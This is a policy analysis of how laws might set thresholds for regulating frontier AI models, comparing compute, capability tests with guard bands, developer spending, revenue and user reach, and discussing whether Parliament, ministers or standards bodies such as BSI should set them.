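Measurement institutes deal with borderline results by using a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the value at which an inspector acts. If a bridge has a weight limit of 40 tonnes and the scales are accurate to within half a tonne, the police might give drivers the benefit of the doubt and prosecute only those whose lorries weigh more than 40.5 tonnes. An inspector would do the reverse for a lift cable that must hold 1,000 kilograms. If the test had a possible error of 20 kilograms, the inspector would reject any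 cable that had not held 1,020.

The same choice arises with AI models. The table shows the guard bands for a cut-off of 50%, if the regulator wants 95% confidence and allows only for sampling error.

| Number of tasks | If the developer gets the benefit of the doubt, the law covers scores above | If the public gets it, the law exempts only scores below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| 400 | 54.1% | 45.9% |
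| 1,600 | 52.1% | 47.9% |

On a test of 100 tasks, a model that scored 55% would be exempt under one rule and covered under the other. Lawmakers could favour the developer on the grounds that the state should prove its case before imposing costly duties, or favour the public on the grounds that wrongly exempting a dangerous model could do much more harm than wrongly covering a safe one. The EU's compute presumption leans towards the public, because the provider has to show that its model does not belong in the class.

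A developer gains from a short, imprecise test if the regulator resolves uncertain results in the developer's favour. Resolving them in the public's favour instead gives the developer a reason to pay for more tasks, since a longer test is its best chance of an exemption. The regulator could also treat a result inside the guard band as a reason for further testing before it decides.

### A two-stage rule

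A law can use compute and capability tests for different purposes. Heim and Koessler propose compute as the initial filter. Vanschoren would reserve the more expensive safety tests for models that are already fairly capable or that developers intend for risky fields.

In the first stage, a developer must notify the regulator before training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. The developer must also protect the model against theft and submit it for testing before release, but has no other duties yet. This threshold is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and it can be that low because crossing it places relatively little burden on a developer.

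In the second stage, an independent tester gives the model 100 unpublished tasks in a dangerous field, with good tools and without the safeguards that make it refuse. The legal cut-off is a true success rate of 50%. The law covers a model that scores above 58.2% and exempts one that scores below 41.8%. A model in between gets another 300 tasks, and the tester applies a narrower band to its score on all 400. If the result is still unclear, the law covers the model until its developer pays for a longer test that gives a clear result.

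Three invented models show how the rule would work. Two are the translation and virus models from the earlier discussion of proxies, and the third is a small hacking model distilled from a much larger one.

| | Translation model | Virus model | Small hacking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| First stage | Must be tested | Must be tested | Below the filter |
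| Score on 100 tasks | 4% | 55% | Not tested |
| Score on all 400 tasks | Not needed | 56% | Not tested |
| Legal category | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Correct? | Yes | Yes | No |

The translation model's developer has to pay for a test and some security, but avoids the heavier duties that a simple compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would impose. The virus model, which that threshold would miss, is covered after the longer test. The hacking model is never tested and so isn't covered, although it would have scored 70%. Lowering the filter to 10^23 FLOP would catch it, but would also mean testing many more harmless models. The law could instead let the regulator test any model on reasonable suspicion, or require tests for models distilled from a covered one.

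This rule is a compound threshold of the kind the UK government asked about in 2024. It requires both enough compute and a dangerous test result, but sets the compute figure low.

Under this rule, the tester looks at the results twice, so a model with a true rate of exactly 50% has almost a 9% chance, rather than 5%, of scoring above one of the upper limits. Slightly wider guard bands would correct this. A harder problem is that a model may be dangerous in a field nobody thought to test.

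### Could the UK apply it?

The UK already has much of the necessary expertise. The AI Security Institute developed Inspect, open-source software for testing language models, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that EU regulators could use it for their benchmarks. In April 2026 the institute judged GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks and found that it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

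The institute has no right of access to the models, and its voluntary access was interrupted in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using such models. Testing had resumed by 12 October. In November, the institute was among the outside organisations that tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before their release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

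A model's test score can also depend on the kind of access the tester has. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos. A tester with access only to Fable might record a low hacking score because the model refused to help.

A UK law that relied on the institute's results could not have classified the models that the institute was unable to test during the interruption. Parliament could treat untested models as covered by the law. That would give developers a good reason to cooperate, but it would also penalise a company whose own government had forbidden it to cooperate. The company might respond by keeping its best models out of Britain.

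British regulators could instead accept results from a trusted American tester, but they would need to know that a score of 55% in one laboratory meant the same as 55% in another. The National Physical Laboratory could help check this by having several laboratories test the same model and comparing their scores, and UKAS could assess whether each laboratory was competent. Both tasks would be new in this field, but measurement institutes and accreditation bodies routinely do similar work for physical measurements.

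## Should the law look at the developer's size or the model's reach instead?

Neither the developer's size nor the model's reach is a good replacement for a measure of the model itself. A threshold based on a company's AI spending suits duties about how the company is run, such as security, but it misses small developers with dangerous models. For harms that grow with use, such as bias, the number of users is a suitable threshold, but nobody can count users before a model is released.

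### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. They estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier.

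Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with drugs and banking. US law regulates drugs mostly one product at a time, because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. They think advanced AI is more like banking, since developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

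Some risks do not come from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign state steals it and builds powerful models of its own. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a company has a highly capable AI agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology and a much weaker model that has it. Separate tests might find little wrong with either, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge.

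Regulating the company also avoids arguments about when an update becomes a new model. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems. It would also have less reason to avoid looking for them. If a law applied only after a developer discovered a dangerous ability, the developer could avoid regulation by not looking.

### Is spending harder to manipulate than compute?

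A developer can often get below a compute threshold by changing its methods. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. A company would find it harder to get below $1 billion in annual research spending without giving up much of its research.

Ball argues in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that companies generally want to grow but try to reduce what they spend on compute, so a compute threshold strengthens an incentive they already have. This argument supports a revenue threshold better than a spending threshold, because research is a cost too. A company that managed to do $1.1 billion of research for $900 million would save money and avoid the law's requirements.

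Accounting choices could have the same effect without any change in the research. Suppose a developer's only large expense is $3 billion of chips that it expects to use for five years. If the law counts the purchase price, the developer is above the $1 billion threshold in the first year. If the law spreads the cost over the chips' working life, the figure is $600 million a year and the developer is never covered. Many companies also use the same chips for research and for serving customers, and would have to divide the cost between the two.

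A developer might also split its research between several subsidiaries, each spending less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this, such as the common-control tests that banking regulators use to identify companies that belong together. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because so few companies work at the frontier.

That is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for partnerships. Suppose a start-up spends $800 million on research and a cloud company contributes $700 million of computing in return for a minority stake. Together they exceed $1 billion, but neither does alone. Counting affiliates, as California's SB 53 does for revenue, might not help, because a minority investor may not be an affiliate.

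Licensing causes a similar difficulty. *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary written before the law passed, argues that a large company could avoid the heaviest duties by customising another developer's model instead of training its own. This is open to doubt because the law's compute total includes both the original training run and any fine-tuning the developer applies to an earlier model.

### Revenue as a measure of size

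Revenue, which several US states use alongside compute, is easier to establish than research spending because companies already report it. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that revenue also identifies the companies best able to bear the cost of regulation, whereas training cost does not, because small companies need to train competitive models too. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in revenue thresholds, but its point about ability to pay is reasonable.

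However, revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024, according to figures in *More on SB 53*. Few of them are likely to train a frontier model. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is also no safer if its developer is a start-up with few customers.

SB 53's revenue test also lags behind capability, because it uses the previous calendar year's figure. If a start-up earned $80 million in 2027, released a leading model in February 2028 and earned $900 million that year, it would not count as a large developer until January 2029. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold could have covered the start-up before the model existed, because it includes planned spending.

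The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would classify developers by both revenue and spending. The "large" tier would require more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in specified spending, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. The "very large" tier would require more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on research but had no revenue would be in neither tier, however capable its model was.

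Lawmakers have also tried thresholds based on the cost of a single model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training compute cost at least $100 million. Legislators added this condition because falling compute prices would otherwise have brought many cheaper models above 10^26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act initially had a $100 million condition too, and covered distilled models. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) reports that amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions.

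### Small developers with dangerous models

If the small laboratory behind the imaginary virus model spent $20 million a year, a $1 billion threshold would be 50 times too high to cover it. It would also miss a small firm that downloaded a capable model and trained it on dangerous material.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this problem and say they have no very good answer to it. If only a few companies behind the frontier were developing such models, a separate set of rules could cover them. If many people could develop them, Ball and Ramakrishnan would put more effort into protecting critical infrastructure. They still think the largest developers need special rules, because new risks are likely to appear at those companies first.

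Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic thresholds based on the developer, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a very influential model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by ordinary measures such as the number of employees, while a huge company in another industry, such as a supermarket chain, may only be experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending would avoid catching the supermarket chain, since its grocery sales would not count, but it would still miss a developer that builds a strong model cheaply.

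Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, prefer compute, combined with other measures, because they think the distinctive risks come from the models rather than from who made them. The two positions are partly compatible. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an intermediate step, a law that covers any developer with at least one model above 10^26 FLOP and regulates the company's risky activities as a whole. That company's smaller models would no longer be left out just because they used little compute.

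### Reach

The EU AI Act treats a model's reach, meaning how widely it is used, as one source of systemic risk. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure. Reaching 10,000 business users does not automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class, because the Commission still has to designate it.

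*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the JRC by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes somebody who asks a chatbot a question but not somebody who reads an article the chatbot wrote, because counting such readers would include almost every internet user.

Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. If a chatbot tends to argue against AI regulation, the effect on one user may be trivial, but the effect on millions of users could change a public debate, even if the model is not especially capable. They consider these harms less severe than the catastrophes that worry other researchers, but almost certain to be happening already.

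One way to measure a model's reach is to count the registered users who send it at least a set number of requests in a month. Services without registration would count IP addresses instead, which is less accurate because one person can use several. The minimum should be above one to exclude people who tried the model only once.

Many people use a model through another company's product, so a developer might count one business customer as a single user even if that customer's app serves a million people. Röttger and colleagues would therefore require every organisation that hosts a model or an app built on it to report its own users, and the regulator would add up the figures for each model. They expect that only hosts with thousands of users would have to report, which would mean hundreds of organisations. A model's reach would start to affect its classification at perhaps millions of users.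 Since nobody knows how users are actually distributed, they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

The EU already applies a user threshold to one AI service. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced extra duties for ChatGPT under that act, a separate law on online services with a threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million such users for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to 31 March, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

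Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that this figure covers only part of ChatGPT's audience, because many conversations do not involve a web search. The omission did not affect ChatGPT's status, because the figure was already more than three times the threshold, but it could decide the status of a smaller service. The figure also counts users of the whole service, so it does not show how many people used each model behind ChatGPT.

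### Before release and after open release

Before release, a developer can only forecast how many people will use a model. An established company can do this well if it plans to put the model into an app with 100 million users, but a start-up can't predict whether its first product will be popular. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can hardly follow rules on handling training data if it learns only after release that they apply. Thresholds based on user numbers are better suited to duties that begin after release, such as monitoring a popular chatbot for political bias.

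Reach is even harder to measure for openly released models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer may never know. Counting downloads is a poor substitute for counting users, because one company might download a model once and serve five million people with it, while a researcher might download it ten times and never use it.

The reporting system that Röttger and colleagues propose would recover part of the total, because companies hosting an open model would report their users. It leaves out individuals who run their own copy, on the grounds that they would add little to a count in the millions. That makes sense when the concern is bias, but it would also miss a single terrorist running the virus model at home.

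Modified copies could also hide a model's reach. If 200 companies each adapted the same open model and served 50,000 people, the total would be 10 million. A regulator that treated every version as a separate model would find none that served more than one million people.

### Comparing the thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues divide thresholds into those based on the developer, the cost of development, the model and its impact. They recommend considering when the figure becomes known, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Arnold and Bernardo add how closely the threshold follows the risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how well it adapts. Neither source rates every threshold on every test, so some entries below are inferences.

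| Threshold | When the figure is known | Ease of measurement | Link to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: revenue | After the end of the year | Easy | Weak |
| Developer: AI research spending | Planned in advance | Moderate; depends on accounting rules | Good for company-wide risks; misses small developers |
| Cost: training compute | Estimated before training | Fairly easy, apart from disputes over what to count | Loose, and changes with training methods |
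| Model: test results | After training | Difficult for many dangerous abilities | Closest for misuse |
| Impact: users or dependent businesses | After release | Fairly easy for hosted models; very hard for open ones | Good for harms that grow with use; poor for rare misuse |

Outsiders can check test results by repeating the tests, but they may need access to data centre records to check compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that compute, revenue and spending thresholds are common in regulation because they are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, though they are only proxies.

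Bommasani and colleagues would choose the measure based on the purpose of the rule. A law meant to spare small businesses could use revenue or the number of employees, one meant to prevent cyberattacks could use tests of hacking ability, and one meant to address widespread disruption could use the model's reach.

### What a standards body could define

Accounting rules already define revenue, so it needs little new work, but research spending needs more. A standard could specify how to treat chips that a company buys, rents or shares between research and customer service. Accounting bodies would be better placed than BSI to write most of this standard, but they would need AI specialists to help decide which activities count as developing a model.

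*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes rules for counting the cost and compute of AI development. It would leave out openly available resources but count data preparation and the teacher models used in distillation. It would also count repeated calculations and abandoned branches of training, because excluding them could let developers hide much of their work, but the European Commission's counting rules exclude repeated calculations and some abandoned work. Both approaches make sense for different purposes, because abandoned experiments are a poor guide to what one model can do but are part of what a company spends on research.

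Reach may be the best candidate for a new standard on AI. BSI's committee could define a user, set the minimum number of requests, decide how to treat modified models and agree a common format for monthly reports. It could then ask several hosting companies to apply the draft to the same anonymised records, to see whether they count the same number of users.

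## Who may set the threshold: Parliament, ministers or a standards body?

Parliament can set a threshold itself or authorise ministers to set it in regulations. A standards body is well suited to working out how to count compute or run a test. It should not choose the figure at which legal duties begin, because voters cannot remove its members and the companies facing those duties may have staff on its committees. These roles overlap somewhat, since a new counting method can bring a model within the law even if the figure stays the same.

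### Four legal routes

The most direct route is to write the compute threshold into an Act. MPs and peers could debate whether 10^25 FLOP was right and amend it, but correcting it later would take another Act, which could be slow. Labour promised in July 2024 to regulate the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of November 2026.

Parliament could instead let ministers set the figure in regulations, as several of the 2026 proposals would. The House of Lords Constitution Committee (2018) considered this a reasonable way to handle details that may need frequent updating, as a compute figure may. But the committee found it "disturbing" that governments' use of such powers had come to depend on what Parliament would accept rather than on principle.

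Neither House can amend regulations, and the Lords has only occasionally rejected them, according to UK Parliament's guide to Lords procedure. If ministers proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and most peers preferred 10^25, the peers could only accept the regulations, perhaps while formally expressing regret, or reject them.

An Act can limit ministers' choice, for example by allowing any figure between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. If ministers then chose 10^28, a court could quash the regulations. Before that, a committee of both Houses could report doubts about whether ministers had the power to make them. The committee's terms of reference, published by UK Parliament, do not let it comment on the regulations' merits, so it could not object to a badly chosen figure within the range. The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings* explains that a separate Lords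 committee reports on the policy content of regulations.

The Act could also refer to a technical standard. If the Act covers "models above the limit in the standard", the committee that writes the standard chooses the figure. The committee has much less power if the Act sets the figure and uses the standard only for the counting method.

Finally, Parliament could let an expert body such as the AI Security Institute designate individual models. The Institute could then cover the hypothetical virus model, trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, without lowering the threshold for other models. The Commonwealth's guidance on drafting laws calls for clear authority when a power is passed on to another body. A UK Parliament report on delegated powers lists the sub-delegation of legislative power under "disturbing new trends".

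Applying Parliament's criteria to one model is a narrower power than writing the criteria. But the two powers would differ little if the Act said only that the Institute could designate "dangerous" models. The EU is more cautious. Its Scientific Panel can alert the Commission to a model, but the Commission decides whether to designate it.

| Route | Who decides | How the threshold changes | Parliament's control |
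|---|---|---|---|
| Figure in an Act | Parliament | Another Act | Can amend the figure |
| Figure in regulations | Ministers, within limits set by the Act | New regulations | Can reject but not amend |
| Act refers to a standard | Parliament, ministers or the standards committee, depending on the wording | New edition, with or without ministers' approval | Strong for a dated edition, weak otherwise |
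| Designation of individual models | Expert body | New decision about each model | Sets the criteria in advance |

### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference names one dated edition of a standard. One set of British regulations, for example, cites a 1976 British Standard and four amendments, each by number and date. The drawback is that when the standard changes, the law still refers to the old edition until someone updates it. Ministers had to amend another set of regulations to include a single amendment slip from June 1988.

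A moving reference adopts whichever edition of a standard is current. This avoids the need to amend the law for each new edition, but it lets a private committee change the law. Suppose an Act covers models above 10^25 FLOP, counted by the current edition of a British standard. The first edition excludes private synthetic data, so the developer in the earlier counting example has a total of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The committee then publishes a second edition that includes those data. The total rises to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer takes on new legal duties without a decision by Parliament or ministers.

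A moving reference is less troubling when a new edition only corrects an error or explains an ambiguous term. But a committee might not know whether a change went further than that, because it would not usually have the compute records of every developer near the threshold.

### Standards that show how to comply

British and EU laws usually use standards to show companies how to comply, rather than to decide which companies the law covers. Toy safety law, for instance, defines what counts as a toy and requires toys to be safe. A standard can give manufacturers a recognised way to show that their toys meet that requirement.

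In Britain, a standard used this way is called a designated standard. *The Ecodesign for Energy-Related Products Regulations 2010* define it as a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted and the Secretary of State has designated, and "with which compliance is not compulsory". A manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements unless evidence shows otherwise.

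According to the government's *Designated standards* guidance, BSI tells officials about new or revised standards, and the responsible department compares each one with the legal requirements. The department leaves judgments of technical quality to BSI. It publishes its proposal to designate the standard, allows 28 days for objections, and normally designates the standard on day 29 if there are none.

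Ministers can designate part of a standard but cannot rewrite it. If a standard for testing AI models had a sound method for assessing hacking capabilities but a poor one for biological capabilities, ministers could designate only the hacking part. Only a standards body could fix the biology part. The government's list of designated standards covers products from toys to cableways and has no category for AI.

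This procedure would need changes before it could support a threshold. When a new designated standard replaces an old one, both give a presumption of conformity for a transition period. That causes little trouble if both editions describe acceptable ways to make a lift safe. But two editions of a counting standard could put the same model on different sides of the threshold, and its developer would choose the lower total.

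EU harmonised standards work in much the same way, except that private European bodies write them at the Commission's request. The main bodies are the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. EU legislation sets the essential requirements, and bodies made up of experts and business representatives supply the technical detail. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* traces this division of work to 1985.

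### James Elliott and the legal status of standards

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on the status of harmonised standards in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). James Elliott, a builder, had laid crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The floors and ceilings cracked, and repairs cost the builder €1.5 million. An Irish court found that the rock contained pyrite, a sulphur mineral, and did not meet an Irish standard copied from a European one.

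The Court of Justice held that the European standard was part of EU law because it determined whether a product received the legal presumption of conformity. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had initiated and monitored the work, and the standard had legal effect only after the Commission published a reference to it. Manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways, but this did not change the Court's conclusion. The Court could therefore interpret the standard. Cuccuru's *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards* describes this as an extension of the Court's jurisdiction.

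The Court also held that the Irish courts did not have to use the standard's test method, because the standard governed access to the European market rather than proof in a contract dispute. A harmonised standard for AI might similarly settle whether a developer had to notify a regulator, but a customer suing over a false statement about a model's training compute might still be able to rely on other evidence.

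### Public access and the cigarette case

If a standard has legal effects, people need to be able to read it. According to *Is it really all about the money*, the non-profit groups Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the European Commission in 2018 for access to four harmonised standards. The Commission refused, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled that refusal in *Public.Resource.Org* because of an overriding public interest in disclosure.

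CEN and CENELEC responded in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that the ruling left their copyright intact. But copyright is worth less to a publisher if people can get the document for free. Fortuna (2024) reported in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* that the decision could hurt what had been a lucrative business.

ISO and IEC brought their own case against the Commission that December. They argue that the Commission should have consulted them and separately assessed whether the public interest justified disclosing international standards (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025).

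A later case is a closer parallel to an AI threshold because it involved a legal limit and a separate measuring method. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and refers to ISO standards for measuring them. A Dutch foundation argued that filter cigarettes on sale exceeded the limits. A Rotterdam court agreed that the ISO method was inadequate because it did not adequately account for smokers blocking part of the filter when they hold a cigarette.

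In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the public must have free access to these standards and that the EU must pay for that access (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). But the foundation could not insist on a different measuring method, because it already had access to the official text. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and again stressed that it did not affect copyright protection. Martin McKee, a public health professor, told Courthouse News that the ruling was good for public health but "only goes so far".

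Legislators chose the cigarette limits, but the ISO method determines how much a cigarette officially emits. Génération Sans Tabac says that tobacco manufacturers developed the standards. As an anti-smoking campaign, it is not a neutral source, but the possibility shows why the choice of method matters.

A committee could also keep a model such as GPT-6 Astra below a legal capability threshold by specifying less helpful software to connect it to the test. Astra's score on one puzzle test depended heavily on which software was used.

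### What force the rulings have in the UK

Under the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*, UK courts do not have to follow judgments the Court of Justice has made since the end of 2020. They may consider the *Public.Resource.Org* and cigarette rulings where relevant. The *James Elliott* judgment is older, so it can still govern the meaning of EU-derived law that the UK has kept and not modified, although the Supreme Court can depart from it. The Supreme Court's deputy president said in an April lecture that courts need to consider carefully how far EU judgments from either period should influence their reading of such law (Sales, 2026).

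A new Act on foundation models would not be EU-derived law of this kind. Parliament could decide what legal effect a standard has and whether people can read it for free. The *Public.Resource.Org* case also depended on an EU regulation about access to the EU institutions' documents, which would not entitle anyone to a document from BSI.

### Expertise, delay and influence

The best argument for using a standards body is its expertise. Few MPs could say whether a developer should count operations that a chip repeats to save memory, but engineers who train models deal with that question regularly. A committee can also test a draft method by asking several laboratories to apply it to the same records. If ISO and IEC then adopted the method, a developer could use the same calculations in the UK, the EU and South Korea, even if their thresholds differed.

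Agreeing a standard, however, often takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The recent European standard on AI cyber security, which grew out of a British code, took about two years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, it would drop by about four-fifths in 18 months. A compute threshold that was sensible in the first draft could therefore be badly out of date by publication. A formula for counting operations would probably stay useful for longer.

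The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because CEN and CENELEC were late with the standards the Commission had asked them to write. The compute threshold for general-purpose models did not depend on those standards, because the Act set the figure and the Commission could publish its own rules for counting compute. A British law could likewise include a simple counting method that applies until a better standard is ready.

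ITU reports that civil society groups, small companies and many delegations from poorer countries lack the time and money to take part in standards meetings, while staff of the largest technology companies attend for up to 80 hours a week. That figure, which ITU takes from Roberts and Ziosi's study, is probably the combined time of several employees. It does not measure how many seats those companies hold or how often they get their way. But a small charity that can attend one meeting a month will find it hard to follow every change to a draft or to oppose changes.

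Industry experts may be right about the technical questions and still have an interest in the answer. A developer's representative would know, for example, if counting private synthetic data would push the company's model over the threshold. Excluding the developer would remove the conflict of interest, but the committee would also lose some of the people who best understand how the data were made.

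Ministers would be less accountable for a threshold that depends on a designated standard than for one set in regulations. If they chose a bad figure in regulations, MPs could question them and voters could replace the government. But under the present procedure for designated standards, ministers could say that BSI was responsible for the method's quality. If the standard were not free, a start-up might also have to buy it just to find out whether the law applied to it.

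### A taskforce for evaluation standards

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisations RAND and Interface, proposes a way to keep the expertise while reducing the delay. A permanent group of vetted, independent researchers within the institutions created by the EU AI Act would publish updated standards for testing general-purpose models, perhaps every 12 months or after an expert warning.

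The standards would promote four qualities in tests. A test has internal validity if its result is true of the model under the test conditions, and external validity if the result is also informative about the model's behaviour in other conditions. Reproducibility means the same data and methods give consistent results. Portability means other organisations can easily run the test on their own equipment.

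A test can have some of these qualities without the others. Suppose ten laboratories got exactly the same score on a hacking test, but all used a version of the model that refused to attack anything. The result would be reproducible, but it would reveal little about what a criminal could do after removing the safeguards. Paskov and colleagues therefore want developers to give the taskforce access to versions without safeguards and let it train models further. They also want developers to document their own tests, including the staff hours spent.

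The taskforce could sit within the Scientific Panel, whose members must be independent of AI companies, or within the Advisory Forum, which can include industry experts. CEN is a permanent member of the forum and cooperates with ISO, so placing the taskforce there might make it easier to turn its work into an international standard. The panel would offer stronger protection against conflicts of interest.

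Paskov and colleagues also want the taskforce to approve outside testers and audit test results from developers, testers and the AI Office. This would make it more useful than a committee that only publishes documents, but if a flaw in the official method caused a bad result, the taskforce would be judging its own work. Britain's AI Security Institute would face a similar problem if it both wrote the standards and tested the models.

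Under the proposal, the Scientific Panel would still advise on which models have systemic risk and the Commission would still decide, so the taskforce would have no power over legal categories. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that the taskforce might struggle to match industry salaries, be slowed by procedure or discourage testers from trying new methods. They also warn that published standards could make people think AI risks were under better control than they were.

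### What the experts wanted

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set thresholds. Researchers at Oxford University, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD ran the survey jointly. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation had 45 participants.

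| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

These results provide some support for a body like a standards committee, which also brings different groups together. But the survey did not offer standards bodies or parliaments as separate choices, and people who want a broad panel to work out a threshold may still want elected politicians to approve it. Participants also valued advice from academics (1.43) more than from AI companies (1.12) or the public (0.66).

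Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.56), and next most strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or AI companies (0.79) for this check. This preference would suit a British arrangement in which UKAS accredited the testers.

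Participants disagreed most about whether some thresholds should be based on training compute. The average score for that statement was 0.28, compared with 1.13 for capability thresholds. Participants agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). They were more positive about using it to identify systems that need further scrutiny (0.68), but private-sector participants averaged −0.17 on that statement and the others 0.79. Participants also agreed that the limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21).

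The private-sector average comes from only about 25 people, so one or two strong opinions could move it noticeably. Schuett and colleagues also did not ask participants whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have suggested to participants that they were. The survey is better evidence about how this group would design a threshold than about whether a country should have one.

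### What Parliament can delegate

Measuring is the easiest task to delegate. Laboratories can apply a published method, UKAS can check their competence, and another laboratory can repeat a disputed test. The law should still let a developer challenge the result, for instance if a tester counted the wrong training run.

The choice of compute threshold should remain with Parliament, or with ministers acting within limits Parliament has set. A standards committee can estimate how many models a threshold would cover, but it has no special authority to decide how much burden on harmless models is acceptable. Parliament or ministers should also set the cut-off for a capability test and decide how much doubt the law should resolve in the developer's favour, since the committee has no special authority on those questions either.

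A standards committee can safely decide some parts of how compute is defined, such as how to record the precision of a chip's arithmetic. It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data or run a teacher model, because the answer can change who has legal duties. Before adopting a definition, officials could apply each option to the records of models near the threshold. If the options would put any model in different categories, ministers should choose between them openly and write the choice into the regulations.

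The Commission's instructions for the standard in the *James Elliott* case show how a government can delegate technical work without losing control of it. The Commission specified which products and properties the work should cover, required annual progress reports and checked the final drafts. It generally allowed only one test method for each property. If the committee wanted more than one, it normally had to show how their results were related and choose one method as the reference.

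British ministers could give BSI similar instructions for training compute. BSI's committee would have to decide which method to use when the design method and the hardware method gave different results. Ministers could then cite a dated edition of the standard in regulations, pay BSI to make it free to read, and decide whether to adopt each later edition.

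## How can a threshold be kept up to date?

Lawmakers can keep a threshold up to date by requiring officials to review it on fixed dates, by tying it to a measurement that changes with the technology, or by letting experts classify models that the threshold misclassifies. American export controls on computers are a useful precedent. Between 1993 and 2002 the US government raised its performance limit nearly a thousandfold, increasingly basing the limit on which computers it could still control rather than on which were dangerous. The European Commission must keep the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold current, but in April 2026 it had still not committed to changing it.

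### American limits on computer exports

The United States requires a licence to export powerful computers to certain countries, because buyers could use them to design weapons or break codes. Until 2006 it rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which measures speed rather than total computation. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. The main disputes were about tier 3, which included China, India, Israel and Russia.

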